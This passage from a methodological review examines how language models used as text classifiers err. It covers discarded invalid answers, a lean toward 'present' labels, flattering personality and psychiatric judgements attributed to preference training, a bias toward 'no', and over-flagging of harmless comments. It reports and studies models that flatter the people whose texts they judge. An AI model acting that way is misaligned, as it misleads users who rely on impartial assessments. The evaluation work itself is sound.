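Discarding invalid answers is harmless only if the model fails on texts at random, and it usually doesn't. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one model declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none of them. Rewording a prompt can also change which items a model answers. Two prompts may then appear to differ in error rate only because the model answered different texts.

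Medical researchers have a long-standing rule for tests that give no clear result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with separate rows for positive, indeterminate and negative results, and an "intention to diagnose" analysis, which counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* applied this rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 ovarian masses, and excluded those answers only in a secondary analysis. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, likewise scores every non-answer as wrong, so that a model can't improve its accuracy by skipping difficult questions.

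Counting non-answers as errors is a fair way to test whether a classifier is useful. It is less suitable for measuring bias toward one answer, because it lowers both TPR and TNR, whatever the model would have answered. Worst-case bounds are better for measuring that bias. To find them, the evaluator calculates each class's rate twice, treating all of that class's non-answers first as wrong and then as right.

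For conscientiousness on Essays, Phi-3 gave valid answers for 219 of the 1,253 positives and 180 of the 1,214 negatives. Among those 399 texts, its TPR was 80% and its TNR 19%, a typical pattern of presence bias. The published rates cover only the sixth of the corpus for which Phi-3 gave valid answers. With the invalid answers included, the TPR could be anywhere from 14% to 97% and the TNR from 3% to 88%. For Llama on openness, the three invalid answers hardly matter, because the TNR stays between 51% and 54% however they are counted.

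Invalid answers are less common in newer models. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on judgements of responsibility and blame, and obtained a usable label from 98.5% of outputs. A single model or topic can still have many refusals when the average is this high, so every row of a results table should report the share of valid answers beside TPR and TNR, ideally for each class separately.

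### The effect of the enriched prompt

Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that enriched prompts systematically bias models towards "present". Their results for Llama on Essays are stronger evidence for this than results from the small MyPersonality sample, because Essays has more than 1,100 texts in each class for every trait. The shares in the last column come from the formula above.

| Trait | TPR / TNR, simple | TPR / TNR, enriched | J, simple → enriched | Share labelled present |
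|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness** | 84% / 30% | 98% / 3% | 0.14 → 0.01 | 77% → 98% |
| **Conscientiousness** | 62% / 46% | 75% / 34% | 0.08 → 0.09 | 58% → 71% |
| **Extraversion** | 64% / 38% | 89% / 15% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 63% → 87% |
| **Agreeableness** | 53% / 52% | 73% / 36% | 0.05 → 0.09 | 51% → 69% |
| **Neuroticism** | 96% / 9% | 100% / 1% | 0.05 → 0.01 | 94% → over 99% |

TPR rose and TNR fell for all five traits. The base rates are all close to 50%, so the model was already over-predicting four of the traits with the simple prompt, and the enriched prompt made this worse. J changed very little except for openness, where it fell almost to zero. For conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, the added descriptions mainly lowered the model's threshold for answering "present" and did little to help it tell the two classes apart.

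The effect is not universal. With the simple prompt, Mistral tended to answer "absent" for agreeableness on MyPersonality, and the enriched prompt made its predictions more balanced, with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 62%. Phi-3 moved in the opposite direction from Llama on two of the Essays traits. Its TPR for conscientiousness fell from 80% to 49% and its TNR rose from 19% to 64%, with a similar but smaller change for agreeableness. Those comparisons used fewer than 400 texts for the simple prompt and the full corpus for the enriched one, so part of the change may come from the difference in texts. Repeating them on only the texts that Phi-3 answered under both prompts would show how much.

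The design of the enriched prompt may explain the shift. Its questionnaire statements described only the presence of the trait. Di Cursi and colleagues had also prepared statements for its absence, such as "Don't talk a lot" for extraversion, but left them out of the template. The adjectives covered both answers, although the extraversion list had more than 40 pointing to "present" and fewer than 30 pointing to "absent". A model that looks for matches between the prompt and the text will find more of them for the answer with more descriptions. The enriched prompt was also longer and included an instruction to consider implicit cues, so the audit can't isolate the effect of this imbalance. It also doesn't show whether a prompt with equal material for both answers would produce the same shift.

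GPT-4 was not tested with the enriched prompt, so the finding about enrichment comes only from four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. All four were old by the standards of late 2026.

### Newer models

Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, tested more recent models on the same Essays corpus. They asked for a "low" or "high" label on all five traits at once, and told the models to rely on writing style and word choice. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, instead of TPR and TNR. Kappa equals J when half the reference labels are "present", so on Essays the two are nearly equal. For GPT-5.4-mini, a small model released in March 2026, kappa was 0.22 for conscientiousness, 0.19 for extraversion, 0.14 for agreeableness, 0.12 for openness and 0.04 for neuroticism. These scores are mostly better than Llama's but still low. A J of 0.22 corresponds to a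 balanced accuracy of 61%.

Harbison and Goel also report the correlation between the model's labels and the reference labels, which can be compared with kappa to detect a lean. The two are equal only when the share labelled "high" matches the base rate. They were equal for conscientiousness and extraversion, so GPT-5.4-mini labelled roughly half the essays "high" on those traits and had no appreciable lean. For neuroticism, the correlation was 0.115 and kappa only 0.044. With a base rate of 50%, the correlation equals J / (2√(q(1 − q))), where q is the share labelled "high". Solving for q gives either 96% or 4%. The model therefore gave nearly everyone the same label for neuroticism, but identifying which label would require the TPR and TNR, which weren't published.

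In a set of 226 introductions that students posted to a course forum, several of the models gave every student the same label for some traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for agreeableness, on which 87% of the students scored high. If that label was "high", the model's accuracy was 87% and its J was zero. The models also predicted traits very poorly from single Facebook statuses, which averaged 17 words. Only 4 of the 50 correlations were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance.

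Other tests show strong biases in both directions. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model inferred users' Big Five traits from their stated preferences. It identified every "high" trait correctly, but its accuracy on "low" traits was between 0 and 40%. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found the opposite bias in Bengali social media posts, where models could default to labels such as "No" or "Neutral". On average, the models missed 80% of the posts that human annotators considered hateful and 75% of those considered sarcastic. The hateful class contained only 46 posts, but a TPR of 20% is far too low for the small sample to explain.

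## Telling a lean toward presence from a lean toward flattery

The TPR and TNR for a single trait show which answer a classifier prefers, but not whether the cause is presence bias or desirability bias. An evaluator can separate the two by also testing an undesirable trait, such as neuroticism.

### The two-sided trait test

The evaluator runs the same model and prompt on at least one desirable trait and one undesirable trait, then compares the errors.

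| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence bias** | Too many "present" | Too many "present" |
| **Desirability bias** | Too many "present" | Too few "present" |
| **Lean toward "absent"** | Too few "present" | Too few "present" |
| **Lean toward the unflattering answer** | Too few "present" | Too many "present" |

If a model has both biases and their effects simply add up, the lean on each trait (TPR minus TNR) gives an estimate of both:

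presence component = (lean on desirable trait + lean on undesirable trait) / 2

desirability component = (lean on desirable trait − lean on undesirable trait) / 2

In the audit by Di Cursi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with the enriched prompt had a lean on Essays of 37 points for agreeableness and 99 for neuroticism. That gives a presence component of 68 points and a desirability component of −31. The model labelled nearly every student neurotic, so flattery does not explain its lean.

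A single pair of traits is weak evidence, because a classifier's lean on a trait can have causes specific to that trait. For example, the students who wrote the Essays texts may have written a lot about their worries, which would raise the neuroticism count without any general bias. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the psychologist Allen Edwards introduced social desirability in 1953 as the relationship between how desirable people judge a trait to be and how likely they are to endorse it. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a classifier by testing more traits, plotting its lean on each against the trait's desirability, and fitting a line. The slope of the line measures desirability bias, and its height at neutral desirability measures presence bias.

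The Big Five include only one undesirable trait for such a plot, but personality questionnaires contain many undesirable statements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) provides a model for the design. It records which trait each of 98 questionnaire statements measures, whether agreement raises or lowers the trait score, and how desirable the statement is on a nine-point scale.

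The evaluator can also word one trait both ways, asking in separate requests whether the writer is neurotic and whether the writer is emotionally stable. A model with presence bias will often answer "yes" to both questions about the same text. Counting these contradictions is an easy first check because it requires no reference labels. A model with desirability bias will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Those answers are consistent with each other, so only reference labels can show that they are too favourable.

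Opposite wordings of a question must be true opposites. A person near the middle of the scale may be neither neurotic nor especially stable, so answering "no" to both wordings would be reasonable. Asking whether the writer is above or below a stated cut-off avoids this problem. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), one survey question described a man working outside the home while a woman looks after the family, and the reversed version described a couple sharing both roles. All the models tested did much worse on the reversed version, which arguably measured a different attitude.

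In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) had models fill in a 100-item questionnaire about themselves, and compared results across traits and wordings. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores on the four desirable traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, while neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. With every item reverse-worded, the average shift was about half as large but still in the flattering direction, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it. These results are about self-description, though, and a model that describes itself favourably may not do the same for the people whose texts it reads.

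### ChatGPT and the Czech letters

Derner and colleagues did test a model on other people's texts. They recruited 155 Czech speakers, chosen to match the population in gender, age and education. Each wrote a job application, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology, making 620 letters of about 200 words each. The writers rated themselves on the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and these self-ratings served as the reference labels. Someone close to each writer, called the "partner" in the study, rated the writer on the same questionnaire. Two trained raters without psychology degrees judged the writers from the letters alone.

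The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. It scored one trait of one letter at a time on the raters' scales, and the researchers averaged five runs. They tried four Czech prompts, which varied in whether they described the trait and whether the instruction came before or after the letter. They grouped all scores into low, neutral and high. The table shows how often the model and the partners each put a letter's author in the same group as the self-report. The model's figures are ranges across the four prompts.

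| Trait | High scorers, model | High scorers, partner | Low scorers, model | Low scorers, partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion** | 70–87% | 88% | 0–8% | 38% |
| **Agreeableness** | 84–91% | 70% | 5–15% | 40% |
| **Conscientiousness** | 18–81% | 63% | 10–15% | 23% |
| **Neuroticism** | 6–31% | 70% | 31–59% | 41% |
| **Openness** | 5–64% | 70% | 13–38% | 50% |

For extraversion, the model matched most of the high scorers and almost none of the low scorers. For neuroticism, it matched at most 31% of the high scorers. Presence bias could explain the extraversion result but not the neuroticism result, because it would produce many matches among high scorers on both traits.

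We can calculate the share of letters rated "high" overall from the number of matches and the average rating in each group. This share is easier to interpret here than TPR and TNR because the model could also answer "neutral".

| Source of the rating | Extraversion rated high | Neuroticism rated high |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-report** | 42% | 32% |
| **Model: instruction, letter** | 71% | 11% |
| **Model: description, instruction, letter** | 86% | 5% |
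| **Model: letter, instruction** | 69% | 31% |
| **Model: description, letter, instruction** | 82% | 11% |
| **Partner** | 56% | 46% |
| **Rater A** | 54% | 60% |
| **Rater B** | 29% | 38% |

With three of the four prompts, the model rated far too many writers extraverted and far too few neurotic, which is the pattern of desirability bias. With the fourth prompt, it over-predicted extraversion but rated about the right number of writers neurotic.

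With that fourth prompt, the model gave the right total number of "high" neuroticism ratings, but it gave them almost equally often to letters by high scorers (31%) and low scorers (30%). Its extraversion ratings were nearly as uninformative. Depending on the prompt, it rated 67% to 80% of the letters by introverts "high", only 3 to 8 percentage points below the share for extraverts.

The letters might have flattered their writers, since job applicants have good reason to sound sociable and calm. To check this, we can compare the self-reports with the ratings of two people who read the same letters. Both raters judged more writers neurotic than the self-reports did, and Rater B judged fewer extraverted. Two raters are a limited check, but their ratings suggest that the model added most of the flattery.

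The partners' ratings also matched 88% of extraverts but only 38% of introverts, so uneven hit rates are not unique to language models. But the partners rated too many people neurotic as well, which looks more like presence bias than flattery. Their ratings were also far more informative than the model's. Across all the letters, their extraversion scores correlated with the self-reports at 0.70, compared with 0.04 at most for the model.

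Derner and colleagues describe a positivity bias in all five traits, but their averages don't fully support that claim. With three of the four prompts, the model rated the letter writers' openness lower, on average, than they rated it themselves. With the plainest prompt, it rated only 5% of the letters by highly open people as high in openness, because it gave nearly every letter the middle score. The flattery is clearest for extraversion and neuroticism.

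The study also reports that the model beat the human raters on several error measures. With the plainest prompt, its average error was smaller than either rater's on all five traits. However, the raters' errors were easy to beat. For extraversion, the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 1.26 for that prompt and 1.30 and 1.42 for the raters. A program that gave every letter a score of 2 out of 4 would have a lower error than all three, at about 1.05. A model can do well on such measures by giving everyone similar scores.

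Later accounts have altered these findings. In their survey of earlier work, Di Cursi and colleagues name the model as GPT-4 and report that human raters consistently outperformed it. The original study tested neither GPT-4 nor any newer model, so it is evidence about a chatbot from early 2023. GPT-5.4-mini gave nearly all the students in Essays the same neuroticism label, but Harbison and Goel don't report which one, so newer results don't settle whether the pattern has persisted.

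### Too many "High" scores in interviews

Letters may encourage people to present themselves well. Interviews about recent emotional experiences, including bad ones, give them less chance to choose a flattering subject. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) collected interviews with 555 American adults, 518 of whom had usable scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used the transcripts to score each trait from 1 to 5.

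All three models put too many people in the "High" group, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. For those traits, the "High" group had nearly 300 more people than the roughly 100 in the self-reports. The models' neuroticism scores were much closer to the self-reports. By the formulas above, a model that strongly over-predicts desirable traits but doesn't over-predict neuroticism has equal amounts of presence bias and desirability bias, which cancel out on neuroticism.

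However, the different cut-offs account for some of the excess. The study counted a model's score as "High" from 3.5 upward, but a person's own score only from 4. The models could give half points, so a rating of 3.5 was enough to move someone from "Moderate" to "High". The size of this effect depends on how many ratings fell between 3.5 and 4. Applying one cut-off to both sets of scores would remove it.

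The same models gave very different results when they answered the ten questionnaire items instead of scoring the traits. The items include desirable and undesirable statements, such as "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". On several items, the models gave too few high scores and too many low ones. For example, about 400 people agreed that they had an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama each predicted agreement for fewer than 100. An active imagination is desirable, so neither presence bias nor desirability bias explains the shortfall.

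The instructions may explain the difference. The item prompt told the models to score only what the person had expressed and to use 3 for anything unclear, while the trait prompt had no such warning. Someone's description of a hard week at work, for example, may reveal little about their imagination. Zhu and colleagues did not test the effect of the warning separately, but the contrast shows that a bias found with one form of question may not appear with another, even on the same transcripts.

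The models' ratings also agreed poorly with people's self-reports. No trait score correlated with self-report above 0.25, and Cohen's kappa stayed below 0.10. Correcting the excess of "High" labels would therefore bring the totals closer to the self-reports, but would do little to identify which people belonged in the "High" group.

### Borderline and narcissistic personality disorder

Psychiatric diagnoses can serve as the undesirable traits in the test, since few people would welcome one. *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) found that the same models diagnosed one disorder too often and another far too rarely.

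The study used seven life stories, taken from Polish interviews of 50 to 70 minutes each. Three came from people with borderline personality disorder, three from people with narcissistic personality disorder and one from a healthy volunteer. Two psychiatrists and two psychologists had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Sixteen models and model variants, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, read every story three times, producing 336 diagnoses. Six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists read the same stories, but one declined to give definite diagnoses.

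| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **Borderline: cases found (recall)** | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| **Borderline: diagnoses that were correct (precision)** | 72.7% | 100% |
| **Borderline: F1** | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| **Narcissistic: cases found (recall)** | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| **Narcissistic: diagnoses that were correct (precision)** | 100% | 100% |
| **Narcissistic: F1** | 6.7 | 50.0 |

These rates imply that the models diagnosed borderline disorder 194 times, although only 144 of the readings were of borderline patients. They gave the narcissistic diagnosis 5 times in another 144 readings. All five came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, each of which recognised only one of the three patients.

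The number of readings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 97.9% rate comes from only three patients' stories, each read 48 times. If one of those stories was unusually typical of the disorder, it would have been easier for every model to diagnose. The study shows that the models made different errors on these stories, but it doesn't provide a reliable error rate for either diagnosis in other patients.

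Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoided the word "narcissist" because it carries a stigma, and that training on human preferences had rewarded agreeable answers. They think "borderline" is increasingly treated as a clinical term rather than an insult. As support, they note that the models judged the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems correctly 41% of the time, compared with 22% for the professionals, so the models had apparently detected a problem without naming it.

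Noticing a problem is easier than identifying the disorder, however, and the wrong answers suggest that the models were not avoiding psychiatric labels in general. They diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times, although none of the patients had it, and wrongly diagnosed borderline disorder 53 times. They made only nine errors on the other four stories, so at least 98 of the 144 readings of narcissistic patients ended in one of these two diagnoses. An aversion to the word "narcissism" could still explain this, but a general reluctance to say unwelcome things could not. The GPT models did show some of that reluctance, with GPT-4o wrongly finding no disorder in 10 of its 21 readings.

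The cases may have been hard to diagnose from a transcript. The professionals also missed two thirds of the narcissistic diagnoses, and their agreement with one another was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.11). A model may also default to borderline disorder when the evidence is unclear because, as Drożdż and colleagues point out, researchers have written far more about it than about other personality disorders.

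The two errors are also linked because the models had to name a single diagnosis, so every unnecessary "borderline" replaced another answer. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each disorder would remove that link. To test the stigma explanation, an evaluator could also replace the disorder's name with its diagnostic criteria. If the models then recognised many more narcissistic patients, the name would be a likely cause. If they still missed them, the problem would lie in the stories or in what the models had learned about the disorder.

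### Preference training as an explanation

Several of these papers trace flattery to how developers tune a model after its initial training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Developers then usually tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare possible answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If people prefer warm and agreeable answers, the model may carry that tone into tasks that call for impartial judgement.

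The explanation is plausible, but the studies here have not tested it. Derner and colleagues offer it as one possibility, alongside openly speculative comparisons with human psychology, and Drożdż and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. Neither study compared the same model before and after preference training.

*PACIFIC* is more definite, attributing its model's errors to a social desirability bias induced by RLHF, but its main result looks more like presence bias. The small model Gemma 3 4B did far better on "high" traits than on "low" ones, even for neuroticism, where a flattering model should have done better on "low" than on "high". The test is not clean, however, because the dataset treats a wish for safety and comfort as a sign of high neuroticism, and a choice such as taking a longer layover to avoid a rush carries little stigma.

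Another experiment in the same paper gave a pattern closer to flattery. Gemma had to choose a suitable answer for a user from four options labelled by trait, and a trait label was also the only description of the user's preferences. It was right for 97.5% of questions about highly extraverted users, but only 7.5% of those about highly neurotic ones. It was also right for only 20% of questions about users low in neuroticism, which desirability bias alone would not predict. The two experiments show how much the same model's apparent bias can change with the task.

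Comparisons between models are not much more conclusive. When Salecha and colleagues increased the number of questions in a prompt from one to ten, GPT-4's answers shifted toward the desirable end by 1.06 human standard deviations, and GPT-3.5's by 0.48. Llama 3 70B's answers shifted by 0.98, but those of Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had also tuned on human preferences, by only 0.18. Preference training alone does not guarantee a large bias. The models also differ in their training text and in other ways, and Salecha and colleagues leave the effects of training data and preference tuning to future research.

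*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by asking them to write as people with high or low levels of each trait. Most tended to produce text low in neuroticism even when the prompt called for high neuroticism, and several wrote agreeable text when told to be disagreeable. This indirectly suggests that the lean toward flattery is not limited to classification. But the study measured the traits with a GPT-4o-based classifier that agreed poorly with human readers on neuroticism. If the classifier overlooked neuroticism, the writing would seem calmer than it was.

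A direct test would have one model label the same texts for several desirable and undesirable traits, once just before preference training and once just after. Both versions would need the same worked examples in the prompt, because the earlier one might otherwise fail to follow the instructions. If preference training causes flattery, the desirability component should rise while the presence component stays about the same. A rise in the presence component alone would mean that training had made the model more likely to answer "present", whether or not the answer was flattering.

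## Finding the cause: question wording, answer options and trigger words

A classifier may lean toward "present", or toward the flattering answer, because of the question's wording, the answer options, particular words or topics in the texts, or a default answer that it gives regardless of the text. These causes need different remedies, so an evaluator has to identify the cause before deciding what to change. For example, rewording the question may not help if a model labels almost any comment about border controls hateful.

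### Changing one thing at a time

The evaluator fixes a set of labelled texts and a baseline prompt, and runs the baseline twice to see how many answers change by chance. The evaluator then changes one element of the prompt, such as the order of the two answers, runs it on the same texts, and recomputes TPR and TNR. Changing several elements at once would make it unclear which of them mattered. Di Cursi and colleagues' enriched prompt did this by combining one-sided cues with other additions.

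Because the texts are the same, only those whose answers changed carry information about the difference. Suppose that 60 texts in the negative class switch from "absent" to "present" and 30 switch the other way. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the change very probably lowered TNR. The positive class needs the same test. If TPR rises about as much as TNR falls, J stays about the same and the change has only made the model more likely to answer "present". If J rises, the change has helped the model recognise the trait.

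*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a single answer to a yes/no question combines a verdict, an answer word and that word's position among the listed options. A model that answers "yes" may have judged the trait present, or it may favour the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. Four versions of a prompt can separate these possibilities.

| Prompt | What differs from the first version |
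|---|---|
| Is the writer's extraversion above the cut-off? Answer yes or no. | |
| Is the writer's extraversion above the cut-off? Answer no or yes. | Position of the answers |
| Is the writer's extraversion at or below the cut-off? Answer yes or no. | Word that means "present" |
| Is the writer's extraversion (A) above the cut-off or (B) at or below it? | No "yes" or "no" |

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares yes/no and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. If a model rejects statements more often when it has to answer "no" than when it picks a multiple-choice option, the word "no" accounts for some of the rejections.

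Error rates show that a change matters, but to learn what the remaining errors have in common, someone has to read a random sample of the false positives. Asking the model to explain them is a poor substitute. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT models why they had flagged harmless comments as toxic, and got generic answers. For the comment "Can you read?", the explanation was that the writer probably meant to belittle someone.

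### Yes/no questions and the habit of agreeing

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. If language models had the same habit, it would be a simple explanation for presence bias, because they would tend to answer "yes" to questions such as "Does the writer show extraversion?"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on five models and nine tasks based on legal texts (seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish). Each question came in five wordings. For a contract clause, the neutral wording asked whether it was "valid" or "void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?". The table gives the share of the 3,394 English questions on which each model chose the first option ("valid" in this example),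 calculated from the published counts. In the last column, choosing the first option means answering "no".

| Model | Neutral choice | Yes/no | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

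Every model chose the first option less often with the yes/no wording than with the neutral question, which is the opposite of acquiescence. The models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral question.

Braun concludes that the models favoured the word "no" even where it meant agreement, but the counts better fit a tendency to reject the proposed answer. Braun compares "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with choices of the second option in the neutral version, and "no" was more common in four of the five models. These answers have opposite meanings, because a "no" to "Do you disagree?" endorses the first option. Every model answered "no" less often than it chose the first option in the neutral version. Llama 3.1, for example, chose the first option in 86% of the neutral questions but gave the equivalent "no" in only 41%. Under either explanation,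 the counts are evidence against a general habit of saying yes.

The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. With the yes/no wording, "no" answers in German more than tripled for Mistral but fell by 24% for GPT-4o. In Polish, they rose for four models and fell for Llama 3.1. Each of these languages had only one task, so the difference from English may come from the tasks rather than the languages.

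A shift toward "no" can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the errors the model made with the neutral question. On one task about confidentiality agreements, 48% of Mistral's answers to the neutral question were false positives, so a shift toward "no" raised its accuracy. On a task about non-compete clauses, Llama 3.3 had only 2% false positives, and the shift lowered its accuracy.

Other studies also find a bias toward "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on yes/no questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge. Half of the correct answers were "yes", but the models moderately favoured "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a result in line with Braun's. None of these experiments asked about personality or symptoms, and Braun tried only one phrasing of each wording. Even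 so, they make it unlikely that a built-in preference for "yes" explains presence bias in general, so an evaluator who finds that bias should look for a more specific cause in the prompt or the texts.

### "Not assessable" and other ways out

With a third answer option, the model doesn't have to guess when a text has no relevant evidence, and one clinical study shows how often a model may choose it.

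*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, most of them still in training. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three interviews. The clinicians watched the videos, while the models read the transcripts. Both groups rated the same 100 symptoms as absent, present or "not assessable", and a panel of three senior psychiatrists agreed on the reference ratings.

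The error counts below cover 300 ratings, one for each symptom in each interview. GPT-5.1's rating is the majority rating from three runs, and the clinicians' rating is the most common one among the 39 to 53 clinicians who rated each video.

| Panel's rating | Rating given | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absent** | Present | 9 | 14 |
| **Absent** | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| **Present** | Absent | 5 | 6 |
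| **Present** | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| **Not assessable** | Present | 10 | 16 |
| **Not assessable** | Absent | 23 | 28 |
| **All errors** | | 84 | 69 |

GPT-5.1 rated fewer absent symptoms "present" than the clinicians did. Overall, it gave 5 more "present" ratings than the panel, while the clinicians gave 22 more, so only the clinicians clearly over-predicted in this test.

GPT-5.1 called 28 absent symptoms "not assessable". Without that option, it would have had to call each one present or absent. Calling them all present would have raised its false positives from 9 to 37, while calling them all absent would have made all 28 answers correct. Lenz and colleagues did not run a version without the option, so their study can't show how many false positives it prevented.

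The lack of video explains some of GPT-5.1's caution. Nine symptoms, such as blunted emotional expression, depend on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases. The clinicians' most common rating for them was never "not assessable". But GPT-5.1 also used this option more often for the other symptoms, in 19.4% of cases compared with 11.4% for the clinicians' most common rating. The prompt's instructions to rely only on the text and not to interpret beyond the definitions may have contributed.

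The published error counts cover only GPT-5.1, which Lenz and colleagues selected because it scored best on these same interviews. Other models may make different errors, and a study of psychosis risk did find over-pathologising.

A longer description of what to look for does not reliably make a classifier better. Lenz and colleagues also ran the models with and without definitions of the symptoms. The definitions raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72, but average accuracy across the ten models fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

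Giving models a default answer for uncertain cases can also produce too many negatives. In the Bengali benchmark *MultiSoc-4D*, the annotation instructions were to answer "No" when unsure about hatefulness or sarcasm. On average, a model labelled 14 of 500 posts hateful, while the human annotators labelled 46 hateful, including about 9 of the model's 14. The models therefore missed about 80% of the hateful posts but had a TNR of about 99%.

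*MultiSoc-4D* attributes these misses to the instructions, but it doesn't compare results with and without the default rule. The human annotators worked under the same rule and labelled three times as many posts hateful, so the rule alone can't explain the result. The number of hateful labels also depends on the model. Claude labelled 26 posts hateful, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each labelled between 9 and 11.

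An evaluator can measure the effect of giving the model an alternative to guessing by running the same texts with three prompts: one that forces a choice between "present" and "absent", one that also allows "cannot tell", and one that tells the model to answer "absent" when unsure. The results should include the share of "cannot tell" answers in each class, because a classifier can avoid false positives by answering "cannot tell" for most texts that lack the trait, without having learned to recognise them.

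### Trigger words and sensitive topics

Hate-speech researchers have studied false positives in particular detail, because a classifier that reacts to the names of groups may silence the people it should protect. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on hate speech without openly hateful words. On two of three datasets, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly had much higher recall than precision, so they labelled too many statements hateful. GPT-3.5 was more balanced.

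Zhang and colleagues attribute the over-prediction to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One harmless example was a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women. In the third dataset, harmless statements rarely combined a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, and the models didn't over-predict. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a comparison between datasets that differ in other ways. Removing the group's name from the headline would test the explanation more directly.

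The format of the question also mattered, but no format was best for every model. Zhang and colleagues tried a yes/no question, a lettered choice, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a request for an explanation and a request to name the target. With Llama 2, only the request for an explanation gave fairly balanced errors on all three datasets. With Mixtral, recall and precision differed by 20 to 50 points on one dataset, whatever the format.

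Wang and colleagues separated the effect of offensive words from other causes. They collected comments that human annotators had labelled harmless, used GPT-4o-mini to find those containing insults, slurs or profanity, and asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. GPT-4o answered "yes" or "no" in one version and gave a rating from 1 to 5 in another. The false positive rates below come from their counts.

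| Harmless comments | Yes/no | Rating of 3 or more | Rating of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IsHate, with offensive terms** | 73% | 90% | 57% |
| **IsHate, without** | 8% | 20% | 3% |
| **SBIC, with offensive terms** | 36% | 61% | 18% |
| **SBIC, without** | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| **Civil Comments, with offensive terms** | 49% | 76% | 17% |
| **Civil Comments, without** | 6% | 15% | 1% |

Offensive words greatly increased the false positive rate in every dataset. But most harmless comments contain no offensive words, so even a low false positive rate among them produces many errors. These comments made up 42% of all false positives from the yes/no question, and a filter for swear words would not fix those errors.

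A rating scale reduces false positives only if the cut-off is strict enough. The yes/no answers correspond to a cut-off somewhere between 3 and 4. A cut-off of 4 looks best in the table only because every comment in this experiment was harmless. A stricter cut-off would also miss more toxic comments.

Some of the errors come from mismatched definitions. The IsHate labels record whether a comment is hate speech, but GPT-4o was asked whether it was toxic. An insult aimed at one person can be toxic without being hate speech, so some of the 73% may be correct judgments of toxicity.

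To test the effect of topic, Wang and colleagues put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and changed only that introduction. GPT-3.5 flagged 1.0% of the comments when the introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented". It flagged 2.1% when the speaker was a Republican in a discussion about politics, and 1.4% when the speaker was a Democrat. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 5.6% with the neutral introduction to 6.6% with the Republican one. GPT-4's rates stayed below 1% throughout. The effects are small, but the introduction must have caused them because the comments were identical.

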